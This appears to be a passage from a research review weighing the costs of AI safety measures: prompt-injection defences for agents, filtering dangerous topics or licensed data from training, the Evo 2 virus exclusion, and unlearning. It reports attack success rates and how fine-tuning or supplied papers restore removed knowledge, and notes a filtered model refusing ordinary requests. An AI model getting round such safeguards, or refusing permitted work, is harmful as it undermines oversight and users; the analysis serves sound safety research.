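Planning in advance is harder still for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner had to prepare for anything that might appear, such as a cookie notice. The average plan had 213 lines of code and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls on AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence, the defended agent solved 57% in at least one of five attempts, but only 28% on a single attempt. Someone who couldn't tell which attempt had worked would get a success rate closer to 28%.

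### Lighter defences

Other defences let the agent plan as it goes. The simplest repeats the user's request after the outside text. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), this raised the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks completed from 67.1% to 82.9%, perhaps because the reminder kept the agent on task. It also cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 45.7% to 25.4%.

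A classifier that looks for hidden instructions stopped more attacks but also interfered with ordinary work. It reduced the attack success rate to 7.9% and the task completion rate to 42.1%. In a smaller test in *CT0* (2026), a guard model cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but the number of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 23 to 13 out of 32.

Another option is tool filtering, in which a model reads the task before the agent starts and removes every tool that the task doesn't seem to need. The evidence conflicts on whether this reduces the share of tasks completed. *Least-Privilege Auditing* found no reduction, and successful attacks fell to 6.5%. In *NOMOS* (2026), however, filtering lowered completed tasks from 79.2% to 58.3% because it removed tools that harmless tasks turned out to need, and 11.8% of attacks still succeeded. The defence proposed in *NOMOS* instead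 checks each tool call against written rules. It stopped every attack and lowered completed tasks by 8.3 percentage points.

### Long tasks, live services and approvals

Most of these experiments used short tasks. Yang, Yu and Desell stopped each run after an hour, and many of the bugs in Lin and colleagues' experiments needed only one edit. Foerster and colleagues limited their undefended agents to 15 steps to save money. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 37.7% of tasks under that limit, compared with a published score of 58.1% with 50 steps, so the gap between CaMeL and an undefended agent would probably be wider if the undefended agent had more steps.

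Small losses can also add up over a long task. Suppose a restriction lowers an agent's chance of getting each step right from 99.5% to 99%, and one mistake ruins the task. Over 10 steps, its success rate falls from 95% to 90%. Over 200 steps, it falls from 37% to 13%. Real agents can correct some mistakes, but they often find those mistakes by running the code. Barring code execution could therefore reduce success much more on a week-long project than it did on SWE-bench.

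Tests also tend to exclude tasks that need a live service, because researchers want the same conditions in every run. AgentDojo's bank and travel agency are simulations, and the graders for Yang, Yu and Desell's computing tasks had to work offline. An agent without a network would almost always fail to put a website online or find out why a payment company was rejecting a request. Benchmarks without such tasks understate how much agents lose on a closed network.

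None of the experiments measured the time people spend approving an agent's actions. Yang, Yu and Desell switched off the permission prompts their agents normally show. *Least-Privilege Auditing* would send suspicious actions to a reviewer, but it counts a task with a blocked action as failed and doesn't estimate the reviewer's time.

A person could spend considerable time approving an agent's test runs. Lin and colleagues counted an average of 8.8 test runs per task in 7,745 published records of coding agents at work. At 30 seconds per approval, this would take 4.4 minutes per task, or more than seven hours for 100 tasks, not counting the time the agent spent waiting for an answer. A company could approve all test runs in advance, but then nobody would check what each run was about to do.

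## What filtering dangerous topics out of training data costs

Filtering a dangerous subject out of the training text usually lowers a model's performance on unrelated subjects only slightly. In the main published experiments, average scores on a broad test of school and university knowledge fell by less than two percentage points. Performance on neighbouring subjects can fall much more. When researchers removed biology and the subjects closest to it from a small model's training text, the model did about as well in medicine, chemistry and environmental science as an unfiltered model trained with a third of the computing. All the test models whose size is public had fewer than 7 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the far larger models that most people use.

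### A keyword list and a classifier

The most detailed experiment is *Deep Ignorance*, which tried to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon from training data. The first of the filter's two steps flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list. To build the list, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model go through 15,231 papers on weapons-related biology and pick out scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. They then dropped terms that had no bearing on biological risk or were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses" but also "bioinformatics".

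The list was crude, and more than half of what it flagged in one set of test documents was harmless. (The 98% and 44% figures that Shilov and colleagues attribute to a classifier describe this list.)

In the second step, a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents checked the text the list had flagged and cleared what was harmless. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they discarded a document if the classifier gave any passage in it more than about a 1% chance of being weapons-related.

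The study compared two main versions of the filter. The strong filter used only the list, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training. The weak filter also used only the list in the main stage, but added the classifier in the final stage, which roughly halved the share of documents removed there.

Even with the classifier, the filter removed a lot of harmless text. The samples in the paper include a news report on oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant of Covid, a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament cancelled in the pandemic, and a programmer's question about protecting C# code from copying. Other samples covered ordinary medicine that a doctor would want a model to know, such as a review of the causes of Crohn's disease and a short article on combining antibiotics.

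The most compute-intensive version of the filter added only 0.83% to the computing used to train the model. About 70% of that went to preparing examples for the classifier and training it, which a developer has to do only once. The rest grows with the amount of text, not the size of the model, so filtering would probably add a smaller percentage for a larger model trained on the same text.

### What the filtered models lost

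O'Brien and colleagues trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of a mix with more scientific papers and worked questions. They tested weapons-related knowledge in two formats. The first was ordinary multiple choice. In the second, they never showed the model the four options together. Instead, they measured the probability it assigned to each option separately and counted the most probable one as its answer. Guessing scores 25% in both formats.

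The other tests in the table cover general knowledge (MMLU), everyday physical reasoning (PIQA), guessing the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) and choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag).

| Filter | Weapons-related, multiple choice | Weapons-related, separate answers | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 76.4% | 47.1% | 55.8% |
| Strong: list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 75.7% | 47.3% | 55.9% |
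| Weak: classifier added in final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 76.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| Classifier in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 78.4% | 51.8% | 55.4% |

In the second format, the filtered models scored at about chance. In multiple choice, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, perhaps because some wrong options are easy to rule out without knowing the subject. The drop doesn't seem to come from a lack of practice with multiple-choice questions. When the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice examples, both gained about two points on the weapons-related test, so the gap between them stayed the same.

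The model trained with the strong filter scored 1.7 points lower on MMLU than the unfiltered model, a loss of almost 9% of the unfiltered model's points above chance. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the drop is probably too large to be explained by luck in which questions were chosen. It might reflect random variation between training runs, because each row of the table appears to come from a single run.

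The LAMBADA scores suggest how large such chance differences can be, since removing virology papers is unlikely to make a model seven points better at guessing the last word of a passage. A second table in the paper gives different scores for the unfiltered model, 51.9% on LAMBADA and 45.7% on MMLU. Against those scores, the weak filter's gain on LAMBADA shrinks to about two points and its loss on MMLU grows from 0.1 points to about one. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large general loss, but it can't distinguish a loss of one point from none.

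The evidence on ordinary biology is weaker. O'Brien and colleagues tested high-school and college biology separately, but their conclusion that there was no apparent net loss covers only abilities outside biology. The two biology subjects have only about 450 questions combined, so a loss of several points could easily be mistaken for chance.

The models were also weak. On the same weapons-related questions, Llama 3.1 8B, an open model of similar size from Meta, scored 64.6%, about 21 points more than the unfiltered model. A more knowledgeable model has more to lose from filtering, and it may also connect its knowledge of one subject more closely to others. The experiment covered only one dangerous subject and used text-only models that weren't trained as chatbots. The researchers warn that removing so much text may change a model in ways that standard tests don't detect.

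### When the model can look things up

A filtered model loses much less when it can read about the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered and unfiltered models a 1,000-question open-book test, with questions meant to be hard for non-experts to answer without the right abstract. Both kinds of model did well when that abstract was in the prompt.

Closed-book scores therefore overstate the loss for legitimate users. An immunologist who pastes a paper into the prompt can still get a good answer about what it says. But the open-book test mainly measured reading, because each answer was in a single abstract. Researchers may also need the model to combine twenty papers, notice that one of them is wrong, or suggest a paper they have never heard of. A filtered model could do much worse at all of these tasks, even with a search engine, because they depend on knowing the field.

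An attacker can supply papers too, which weakens the filter as a safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues therefore combined filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that disrupts how a model represents dangerous text. Models with both protections resisted answering even when the prompt included the abstract.

That extra protection would also prevent the immunologist from making up for the filter by supplying the paper. It also failed against an attacker who trained the model further on the subject and then supplied the text. The developer of a downloadable model could therefore lose much of the benefit of open-book use and still not stop a determined attacker.

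### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents also removes text unrelated to the filtered topic. When Rathi and Radford ran a document classifier over their training text, it marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were about medicine. It also missed many documents with some medical content, since about 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens instead.

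1. They started with an existing tool that breaks down the internal activity of an open Google model into thousands of features, each of which responds to a certain kind of text. They picked out 600 that respond to medicine.
2. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activity, so that all of "insert the catheter" would count and not just the last word.
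3. They trained a small classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens and ran it over the whole training text. It takes account of the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program.
4. During training, the model either read the medical tokens without learning to predict them, which is called masking, or saw a placeholder instead of them, which is called removal.

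To test how filtering out one subject harms a nearby one, Rathi and Radford trained a series of 521-million-parameter models with increasingly strict filters, which removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They measured each model's error in predicting medical papers, which they wanted to raise, and biology papers, which they wanted to keep low. Plotting one error against the other gives a curve. A stricter filter moves the model along it, raising the error on both subjects.

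Token filtering and document filtering each have a curve that plots the model's error on biology against its ignorance of medicine. At any given level of medical ignorance, token filtering left the model with a lower error on biology than document filtering did. It did not remove the trade-off entirely, because medicine and biology overlap too much. A developer who wants a model to know almost no medicine must accept some loss in biology, and the curve shows how much. A single pair of scores would hide this, because a developer could report only the best-looking point on the curve.

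The advantage of token filtering grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the compute slowdown on medical text was more than 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering.

The larger figure is much less certain than the smaller one. Rathi and Radford scaled the training text with the size of the model, so computing rose roughly with the square of the number of parameters. Their smallest model, at 61 million parameters, would have used about a 900th as much computing as the largest. That range easily covers a slowdown of 30 but not one of 7,000, so the larger figure depends on extending the curve to models smaller than any in the series. Token filtering probably does remove far more, but the true slowdown could be several times larger or smaller than 7,000.

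The filtered models scored around chance on multiple-choice questions from two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. Scores in other sciences and in non-science subjects did not noticeably fall.

Open-ended questions showed more clearly what a filtered model is like to use. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models as chatbots, asked them common health questions and had a Claude model grade the replies. Token filtering made correct answers about 10 times rarer according to the paper's main text, and up to 20 times rarer according to a figure caption. Replies to ordinary requests got very slightly worse, but that result comes from one training run.

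The wrong answers were often fluent. One model's answer attributed botulism in adults, a form of food poisoning, to bullying, peer pressure and social media. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the same model produced an answer about temperatures below freezing. These small models would make mistakes even without filtering, but their answers illustrate a problem that a fall in accuracy doesn't measure. A filtered model may not detect that it is missing a subject, and a user who knows no medicine may believe what it makes up.

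Such models might also gain less from search than the ones in *Deep Ignorance*, which had kept enough ordinary biology to follow an abstract. The models trained by Rathi and Radford could repeat medical terms from a question but almost always used them wrongly, so a medical paper would probably not help them much. If so, filtering out a whole field would harm legitimate users more than a narrower filter would, but it would also be harder for an attacker with a search engine to get around. Rathi and Radford report no open-book test that could settle this.

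### Refusing the right questions

A developer may want a filtered model to say it can't help rather than invent an answer. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer other requests. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and refused other requests at nearly the same rate.

The document-filtered model did much worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, which would make it useless as a general assistant. None of the multiple-choice tests had revealed this problem, so a developer who relied on them would have discovered it only after training the model to refuse.

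Filtering also makes it harder for models to tell the filtered subjects apart. The filtered models could recognise medical text almost as well as the unfiltered one, probably because it looked unfamiliar to them. But small models trained with token filtering had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filtered out both subjects might struggle to teach the model to refuse questions about one but attempt those about the other.

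Filtering only the later part of the training text would save some work, but the model would still learn much of the dangerous knowledge. In the same paper, starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it around ten times less effective.

### Anthropic's weapons filter

Chen and colleagues tested a weapons filter at Anthropic that cut the model's margin above chance on hazardous questions by about a third. At the setting they chose, the filter did not significantly lower results on chemistry and biology questions, on MMLU as a whole, or on mathematics, prose and code.

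Some filter settings lowered the mathematics score and others raised it, with no clear pattern. For prose and code, the researchers measured how well the model predicted text. This measure is sensitive to small changes but doesn't show whether the programs the model writes would run.

This test was also easy to pass because the unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to lose. It scored less than nine points above chance on the hazardous questions. A filter that removes more would probably do more damage. The researchers also appear to have chosen their setting after comparing results from several, which could make the side effects look slightly smaller than they are.

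Still, the experiment adds to *Deep Ignorance* because it covered more kinds of weapon and came from a company that builds leading models. It also showed that a developer doesn't need its best model to sort the documents. The large Claude model that did best on the labelled test documents was too expensive to run on all the training text, but a much smaller model did almost as well, scoring 0.94 against 0.96 on a measure that combines how much of the harmful text a classifier finds with how often the text it flags is harmful.

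### Confining a subject to part of the network

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues published selective gradient masking, a method that confines the unwanted subject to a reserved part of the network, which the developer later sets to zero. The method allows for some wrong labels. For some of the text on other subjects, the developer trains the model with the reserved part switched off, so that the rest learns to work without it. The developer trains the whole network on unlabelled text as usual.

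The researchers tried this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on the English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. They compared the method with a weak filter, which left out biology articles, and a strict filter, which also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows the compute penalty for each method, which is the share of its training compute that an unfiltered model could skip and still predict the text as well as the model trained with that method.

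| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

A penalty of 67% means that an unfiltered model could have matched the filtered one with 33% of the computing, which is a slowdown of 3. A penalty of 38% is a slowdown of 1.6, and 5% is barely a slowdown at all. (Elsewhere the paper gives this last penalty as 6%.)

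The two filters improved the models' general knowledge because Shilov and colleagues kept the total amount of training the same. With the biology articles removed, more of that training was on history, geography and culture. A developer that trained for less time on the smaller collection would not get this benefit.

The strict filter raised the biology penalty by only one point, very little gain for the damage it did to medicine and chemistry. Even the weak filter imposed a 7% penalty on these neighbouring subjects, although it left their articles in place, because some of what a model knows about medicine comes from reading about biology. The researchers expect this penalty to grow as filters get more accurate, since the weak filter missed some biology that was still helping. Better classifiers can therefore stop a filter from discarding unrelated articles, such as those on basketball,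 but they can't prevent losses in closely related subjects.

Selective gradient masking reduced performance more than the weak filter did on everything the researchers wanted to keep. But it also removed more biology, with a slowdown factor of about 100 compared with 20 for the filter, and labelling mistakes affected it less. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the part of the model reserved for Spanish, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

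With an ordinary filter, the model would have learned from all 144 million. A developer who can tolerate missed documents doesn't have to discard everything suspicious, so on a subject that is hard to label, the model might lose less useful knowledge with this method than with a filter strict enough to be safe. The amount that leaked into the rest of the network also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though that is a very small range.

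In the main Wikipedia experiment, even the complete model was poor at biology. It was about as good at the subject as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computing, a penalty of 85%. This is the model that approved users, such as biologists, would have received, since the reserved part is supposed to let a developer give them the complete version. Confining biology to so few parameters seems to have kept the model from learning it properly.

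A looser version, which let biology text change more of the network, reduced that penalty to 30%. But after removal, its biology penalty was 88%, lower than the weak filter's 95%. A developer using this method therefore has to choose between serving approved users well and keeping the subject from everyone else.

Shilov and colleagues measured only how well their models predicted text, and the models were too small to test for dangerous abilities. Biology made up almost 4% of their training text, and they think truly dangerous material would make up less in practice. Removing a rarer subject would take less text away from the model, but the method would also have fewer examples from which to learn where the subject belongs.

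### What developers disclose

Filtering is already common among large developers. O'Brien and colleagues list OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic among those that have mentioned removing harmful content from their training text, and Rathi and Radford write that most leading laboratories do some basic filtering for safety. The public descriptions are short, and readers can't tell from OpenAI's statement about its gpt-oss models, for example, how much harmless biology text the filter also removed.

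Anthropic disclosed more about its experiment's methods. Chen and colleagues describe their classifiers, tests and scores, but they give the size of their model only as "medium" and don't report what share of the training text they removed. As a result, nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment or compare it properly with *Deep Ignorance*.

Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies say little about their training text because of competition and the risk of copyright claims. She said few academic or non-profit groups can do this research because it takes so much time and money. Her team paid $476,000 for the computing to train its models, which were much weaker than commercial ones.

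Work published in 2026 has still not covered the largest models. Rathi and Radford tested models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and called for tests on models larger than 7 billion. The modular method GRAM was tested at up to 5 billion. Larger models might lose less general ability, because they can learn more from the text that remains. They might also infer more of the filtered subject from that text. A developer would then need a stricter filter to get the same protection, and the model would lose more knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

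To measure how filtering affects a model's abilities, a developer has to compare the filtered model with an unfiltered one. For a leading model, that would mean paying for another very expensive training run, so the companies that filter may not know exactly what their models lose.

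## What leaving out whole categories of training data costs

Developers also leave out data because of its owner, licence or type. The loss ranges from almost nothing to a whole ability. Leaving out websites that refuse AI crawlers removed 8% of one training set and hardly changed a small model's general knowledge. Models trained only on openly licensed text matched older models trained on ordinary web text with a similar amount of computing. But a DNA model trained without data on viruses that infect animals and plants couldn't predict how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses.

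A rule about ownership excludes documents regardless of their content, unlike a topic filter. If a newspaper refuses permission, the developer loses the paper's recipes along with its war reporting. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), only 1,431 of 2,657 training articles had a licence permissive enough for a model meant for public release, so the licensing rule excluded the other 46%.

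### Openly licensed text only

The largest test of a licence rule is the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text that Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered from 30 sources and described in *The Common Pile v0.1*. It includes research papers, computer code, court decisions, patents, old books, Wikipedia and transcripts of YouTube videos. A licence counted as open only if it let anyone use, change and share the work for any purpose, which ruled out licences that forbid commercial use. The researchers also rejected sources whose licence labels they didn't trust, because people often repost copyrighted work under a licence they have no right to grant.

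One experiment isolated the effect of the text by training identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several collections. The model trained on the Common Pile averaged 40.8%, and one trained on FineWeb, a carefully cleaned collection of ordinary web pages, averaged 43.7%. Models trained on three earlier collections of openly licensed text averaged between 36.2% and 37.6%, so careful selection had closed much of the gap with FineWeb.

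The remaining loss was uneven. The two models were level on ARC, a set of school science questions, but the Common Pile model was behind on two tests of everyday reasoning, by 8.3 points on HellaSwag and 7.6 on PIQA. Kandpal and colleagues point to research linking HellaSwag scores to personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports, which the Common Pile mostly lacks. Scientists often publish under open licences, but people who write about their hobbies seldom attach any licence. Some of the gap may also come from the good deal of code in the Common Pile mixture, since none of these tests involved programming.

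Kandpal and colleagues then trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. They compared each with models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens of unlicensed text. The table shows some of the results. HumanEval is a programming test, and a problem counted as solved if any of ten attempts worked.

| Model | Training tokens | Average of 11 tests | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
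|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 1 trillion | 54.7% | 42.4% | 62.6% | 36.5% |
| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 53.4% | 34.8% | 76.2% | 19.9% |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 54.5% | 40.3% | 72.6% | 27.6% |
| Comma | 2 trillion | 57.4% | 49.8% | 64.4% | 44.2% |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8% | 45.8% | 76.2% | 26.1% |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 58.8% | 48.5% | 74.1% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3% | 77.0% | 77.0% | 94.5% |

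On average, Comma matched the models it was compared with, as better programming scores made up for worse scores on everyday reasoning. But those models came out in 2023 and 2024, and newer ones were well ahead of them by the time Comma appeared in June 2025. Qwen3 8B, a recent model of about the same size, averaged 16.6 points more than the first Comma model, and Qwen3 8B was itself small compared with the leading commercial models.

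Most of that gap can't be attributed to the licences, because Qwen3 8B took about 41 times as much computing to train as the first Comma model, by the 6ND formula. However, a developer who followed the licence rule would struggle to use that much computing well. After cleaning, the Common Pile came to 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens. Over a third of that was patents, which Kandpal and colleagues used sparingly because they differ so much from ordinary text. Reaching 36 trillion tokens would require going through the whole collection 78 times. The second Comma model was already trained on some sources up to 16 times, and the researchers expect diminishing returns from that much repetition.

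A licence rule therefore limits training in two ways. It removes particular kinds of writing, which made a difference of about three points in the test with identical models. It also causes a shortage of text, which matters more as training runs grow and which comparisons on equal budgets leave out. The shortage may ease, since about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later.

The available 2026 results don't test the rule on a larger model. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on about 170 billion tokens from the Common Pile. It did better than other openly licensed models of about its size, but worse than the 7-billion-parameter Comma and the models trained on unlicensed text. *Multi-SFT* (2026) applies a licence rule only to the examples that teach a pretrained model to follow instructions. Three sizes of the European model EuroLLM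 trained on these examples scored 0.6 to 2.2 points higher on multilingual tests than the official versions. This stage needs far less text than pretraining, so a shortage is less likely to matter.

### Websites that refuse crawlers

A website's owner can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Many more sites began doing this in mid-2023, after it became widely known that AI companies were training on web text. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues measured what a model loses if its developer respects these requests. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and removed every page from sites that blocked any of the main AI crawlers in January 2025. Crawlers had copied many of these pages before the owners objected. News, science and health sites had the most pages removed.

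The researchers use the term "data compliance gap" for the capability lost by leaving these sites out, which is the score with them minus the score without. They measured it in two ways.

1. **Training from scratch.** They trained one model on the full collection and another on the reduced one, then compared their scores. This measures the gap directly but requires two complete training runs.
2. **Continued training.** They took a model already trained on the reduced collection and trained copies of it a little further. One copy saw only permitted text, while others also saw the missing news, medical, or maths and science pages. This is cheaper, and it's also what a developer would do after buying a licence late in training.

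The models had 1.5 billion parameters and were each trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens. The model with all the text averaged 42.5% on ten general tests, and the one without the opted-out sites averaged 42.8%. The restricted model came out ahead only because it happened to score 5.3 points higher on one test, Winogrande. Without that test, it was 0.3 points behind. Either way, the difference is too small to matter. But this comparison, too, gave both models the same amount of training text, so it doesn't measure the effect of any shortage.

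Fan and colleagues next removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out, which took away about another 4% of the tokens. The average was still 42.6%, and the model did no worse on questions about political claims or about facts that change over time. The researchers attribute this to other sites repeating the news. Documents that shared a run of 50 words or word pieces with a *New York Times* article made up 0.354% of the full collection and 0.267% of the reduced one, a drop of only a quarter. Many of the remaining documents came from blogs and other sites that had republished the newspaper's articles and didn't block crawlers themselves.

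This is convenient for the developer, but it means respecting the opt-outs gives publishers only part of what they asked for. The restricted model did repeat slightly shorter passages from the newspaper word for word.

The restricted model was, however, noticeably worse at facts that come from tables and lists, and at spotting false statements written to mislead a model. Fan and colleagues suggest that scientific and medical sites supply many of those facts and that newspapers help models spot the false statements.

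Medicine was the only field in which adding back the missing pages made a consistent difference. After 1.7 trillion tokens of training, a model given pages from medical sites such as WebMD and JAMA Network near the end of training scored 63.0% on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research papers, compared with 61.4% without those pages. On a second set of health and science questions, it scored 46.9% with the pages and 44.5% without them. After only 100 billion tokens, the medical pages made no clear difference.

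These gains are small. PubMedQA's usual test set has 500 questions, so 1.6 points is eight questions. On the second set, adding maths and science pages also raised the score by 1.1 points, which suggests that part of the 2.4-point gain is chance. The missing medical pages also came to about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion for news, so medicine may have gained more partly because the model saw more of it. Still, it makes sense that performance on specialist medicine would drop first, because people are more likely to repost a news story on another site than the methods section of a clinical trial.

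### A DNA model without animal and plant viruses

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California, works like a language model but reads DNA instead of words. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they trained the larger version, which has 40 billion parameters, on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of genetic code. Biologists can use the model to estimate whether a mutation is harmful. It calculates how probable a DNA sequence is with and without the mutation, and a large drop in probability suggests that the mutation damages something important.

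The developers released Evo 2 for anyone to download. To make it less useful for designing dangerous viruses, they excluded from its training data the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus. They kept the genomes of bacteriophages, which infect bacteria.

The exclusion worked as intended. Evo 2 was poor at predicting the DNA of the missing viruses, and its scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements. On human and bacterial proteins, it was competitive with the best comparable models. According to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*, it produced only random DNA when researchers prompted it for human viruses.

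Eukaryotes include plants, fungi and every animal, so the rule also removed viruses of crops and livestock and many that harm nobody. Virologists lose the most. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, warn that such limits may hold back vaccine design, where speed matters most during an epidemic. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, which presents a model built for virology, cites biosafety as one reason general biological models have been of limited use in the field. Researchers can get around the exclusion by building a separate model, but a small laboratory may not be able to afford it. Jassi Pannu, one of Black's co-authors, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that "legitimate researchers should have access" to the sensitive data, though not through anonymous downloads.

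Later training can partly restore what Evo 2 lacks. After Black and colleagues trained it further on some of the missing data, its score on a virus-related prediction task rose from chance (0.5) to 0.59. A specialised tool scored 0.8. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that the improvement carried over well to close relatives of the viruses used in the extra training, but much less to distant ones. Leaving out the data is therefore a weaker safeguard than it first appears, although a virologist who added it back would still not have the best tool.

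Nobody has trained a version of Evo 2 with the viruses included, so it's impossible to say how good the model would have been with them. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* makes that comparison for protein models, which read the building blocks of proteins instead of DNA. The researchers trained matching models with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. As the models grew, the unfiltered ones became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The filtered ones improved only 36% as much, so the gap widened with size. On all other proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

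Most of the performance that the largest filtered model lost was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, because the unfiltered models had learned that family best. When the researchers removed only some viral families from the training data, the models lost little performance on the others. Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance but slightly worsened performance on other proteins.

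### Copies elsewhere

These results fit a simple explanation. A model loses little when other sources repeat the missing information, and a lot when the excluded data was the only source. Suppose a fact appears on n websites and each has a probability p of opting out, independently of the others. Then

chance that the fact disappears = pⁿ

If each site has an 8% chance of being excluded, a fact that appears on only one site has an 8% chance of disappearing, but a fact on three sites has a 0.05% chance. Widely reported news is therefore almost certain to survive. Even a licence rule that removed 46% of articles would eliminate only about one in 2,400 of the facts that appear in ten articles.

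Real exclusions remove more facts than the formula predicts, because similar sources tend to be excluded together. Large medical publishers often block crawlers, and hobby blogs rarely carry an open licence, so every copy of a fact in those fields may be missing. Evo 2 is the extreme case, because its developers excluded a whole category of genomes. That made p equal to 1, however many databases held copies. The formula also doesn't account for a model learning a fact less well when most but not all of its copies are removed.

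A developer could estimate the loss before paying for a training run by checking how much of the text it plans to exclude also appears in the text it will keep. Fan and colleagues ran a crude version of this check on newspaper articles. Their test finds only copied wording, so it would miss facts that other sites report in their own words and would overestimate the loss.

It's less clear what happens in much larger language models. They can learn a fact from fewer copies, so excluding some of those copies may affect them less. But they also memorise more details that appear in only one place, so they could lose more when that place is excluded. Fan and colleagues think their own models were probably too small to memorise much, and they leave open whether the gap would grow with size.

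## What unlearning costs

A developer can try to make a trained model forget a subject instead of training a new model without it. On a small model this takes minutes, and scores on general knowledge may fall by only a point or two, but scores on neighbouring subjects fall far more. When researchers made an open model called Zephyr-7B forget hazardous biology and hacking, its average on a broad knowledge test fell from 58.1% to 57.1%, but its score on ordinary virology fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what it would get by guessing. Modest further training can often restore much of the lost knowledge.

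### A weight between two aims

Most unlearning methods train the finished model further on two kinds of text. The forget text covers the subject to remove. The retain text covers things the model should still know, and is often taken from Wikipedia. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, write the usual objective as a weighted sum. Without an optional penalty for straying too far from the original model, it is

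total loss = (forget weight × forget loss) + (retain weight × retain loss)

Training minimizes the total of the retain loss and the forget loss. The retain loss is small when the model handles the retain text well, and the forget loss is small when it handles the forget text badly. In gradient ascent, the forget loss is the model's prediction error on the forget text with the sign reversed, so predicting that text worse lowers the total. Other methods scramble the model's internal activity on the forget text.

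The two aims conflict because the same changes affect both kinds of knowledge. In an invented example, x is how thoroughly training has scrambled the unwanted subject, from 0 (untouched) to 1 (completely scrambled). The forget loss is (1 − x)² and the retain loss is x². With a forget weight of w and a retain weight of 1, the weighted total loss is smallest when x = w ÷ (1 + w). The model scores 60 − 35x on hazardous questions and 58 − 10x² on general ones.

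| Forget weight | x | Hazardous questions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.0% | 58.0% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 42.5% | 55.5% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 33.8% | 52.4% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 28.5% | 49.9% |

Raising the weight from 0 to 1 removes seven points of hazardous knowledge for each point of general knowledge lost, but raising it from 3 to 9 removes only about two. Two laboratories using the same method could report very different losses if they chose different weights.

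### The WMDP test and the RMU method

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, applied unlearning to knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The first release had 4,157 questions, and the published version has 3,668. O'Brien and colleagues later adapted the biology questions for *Deep Ignorance*.

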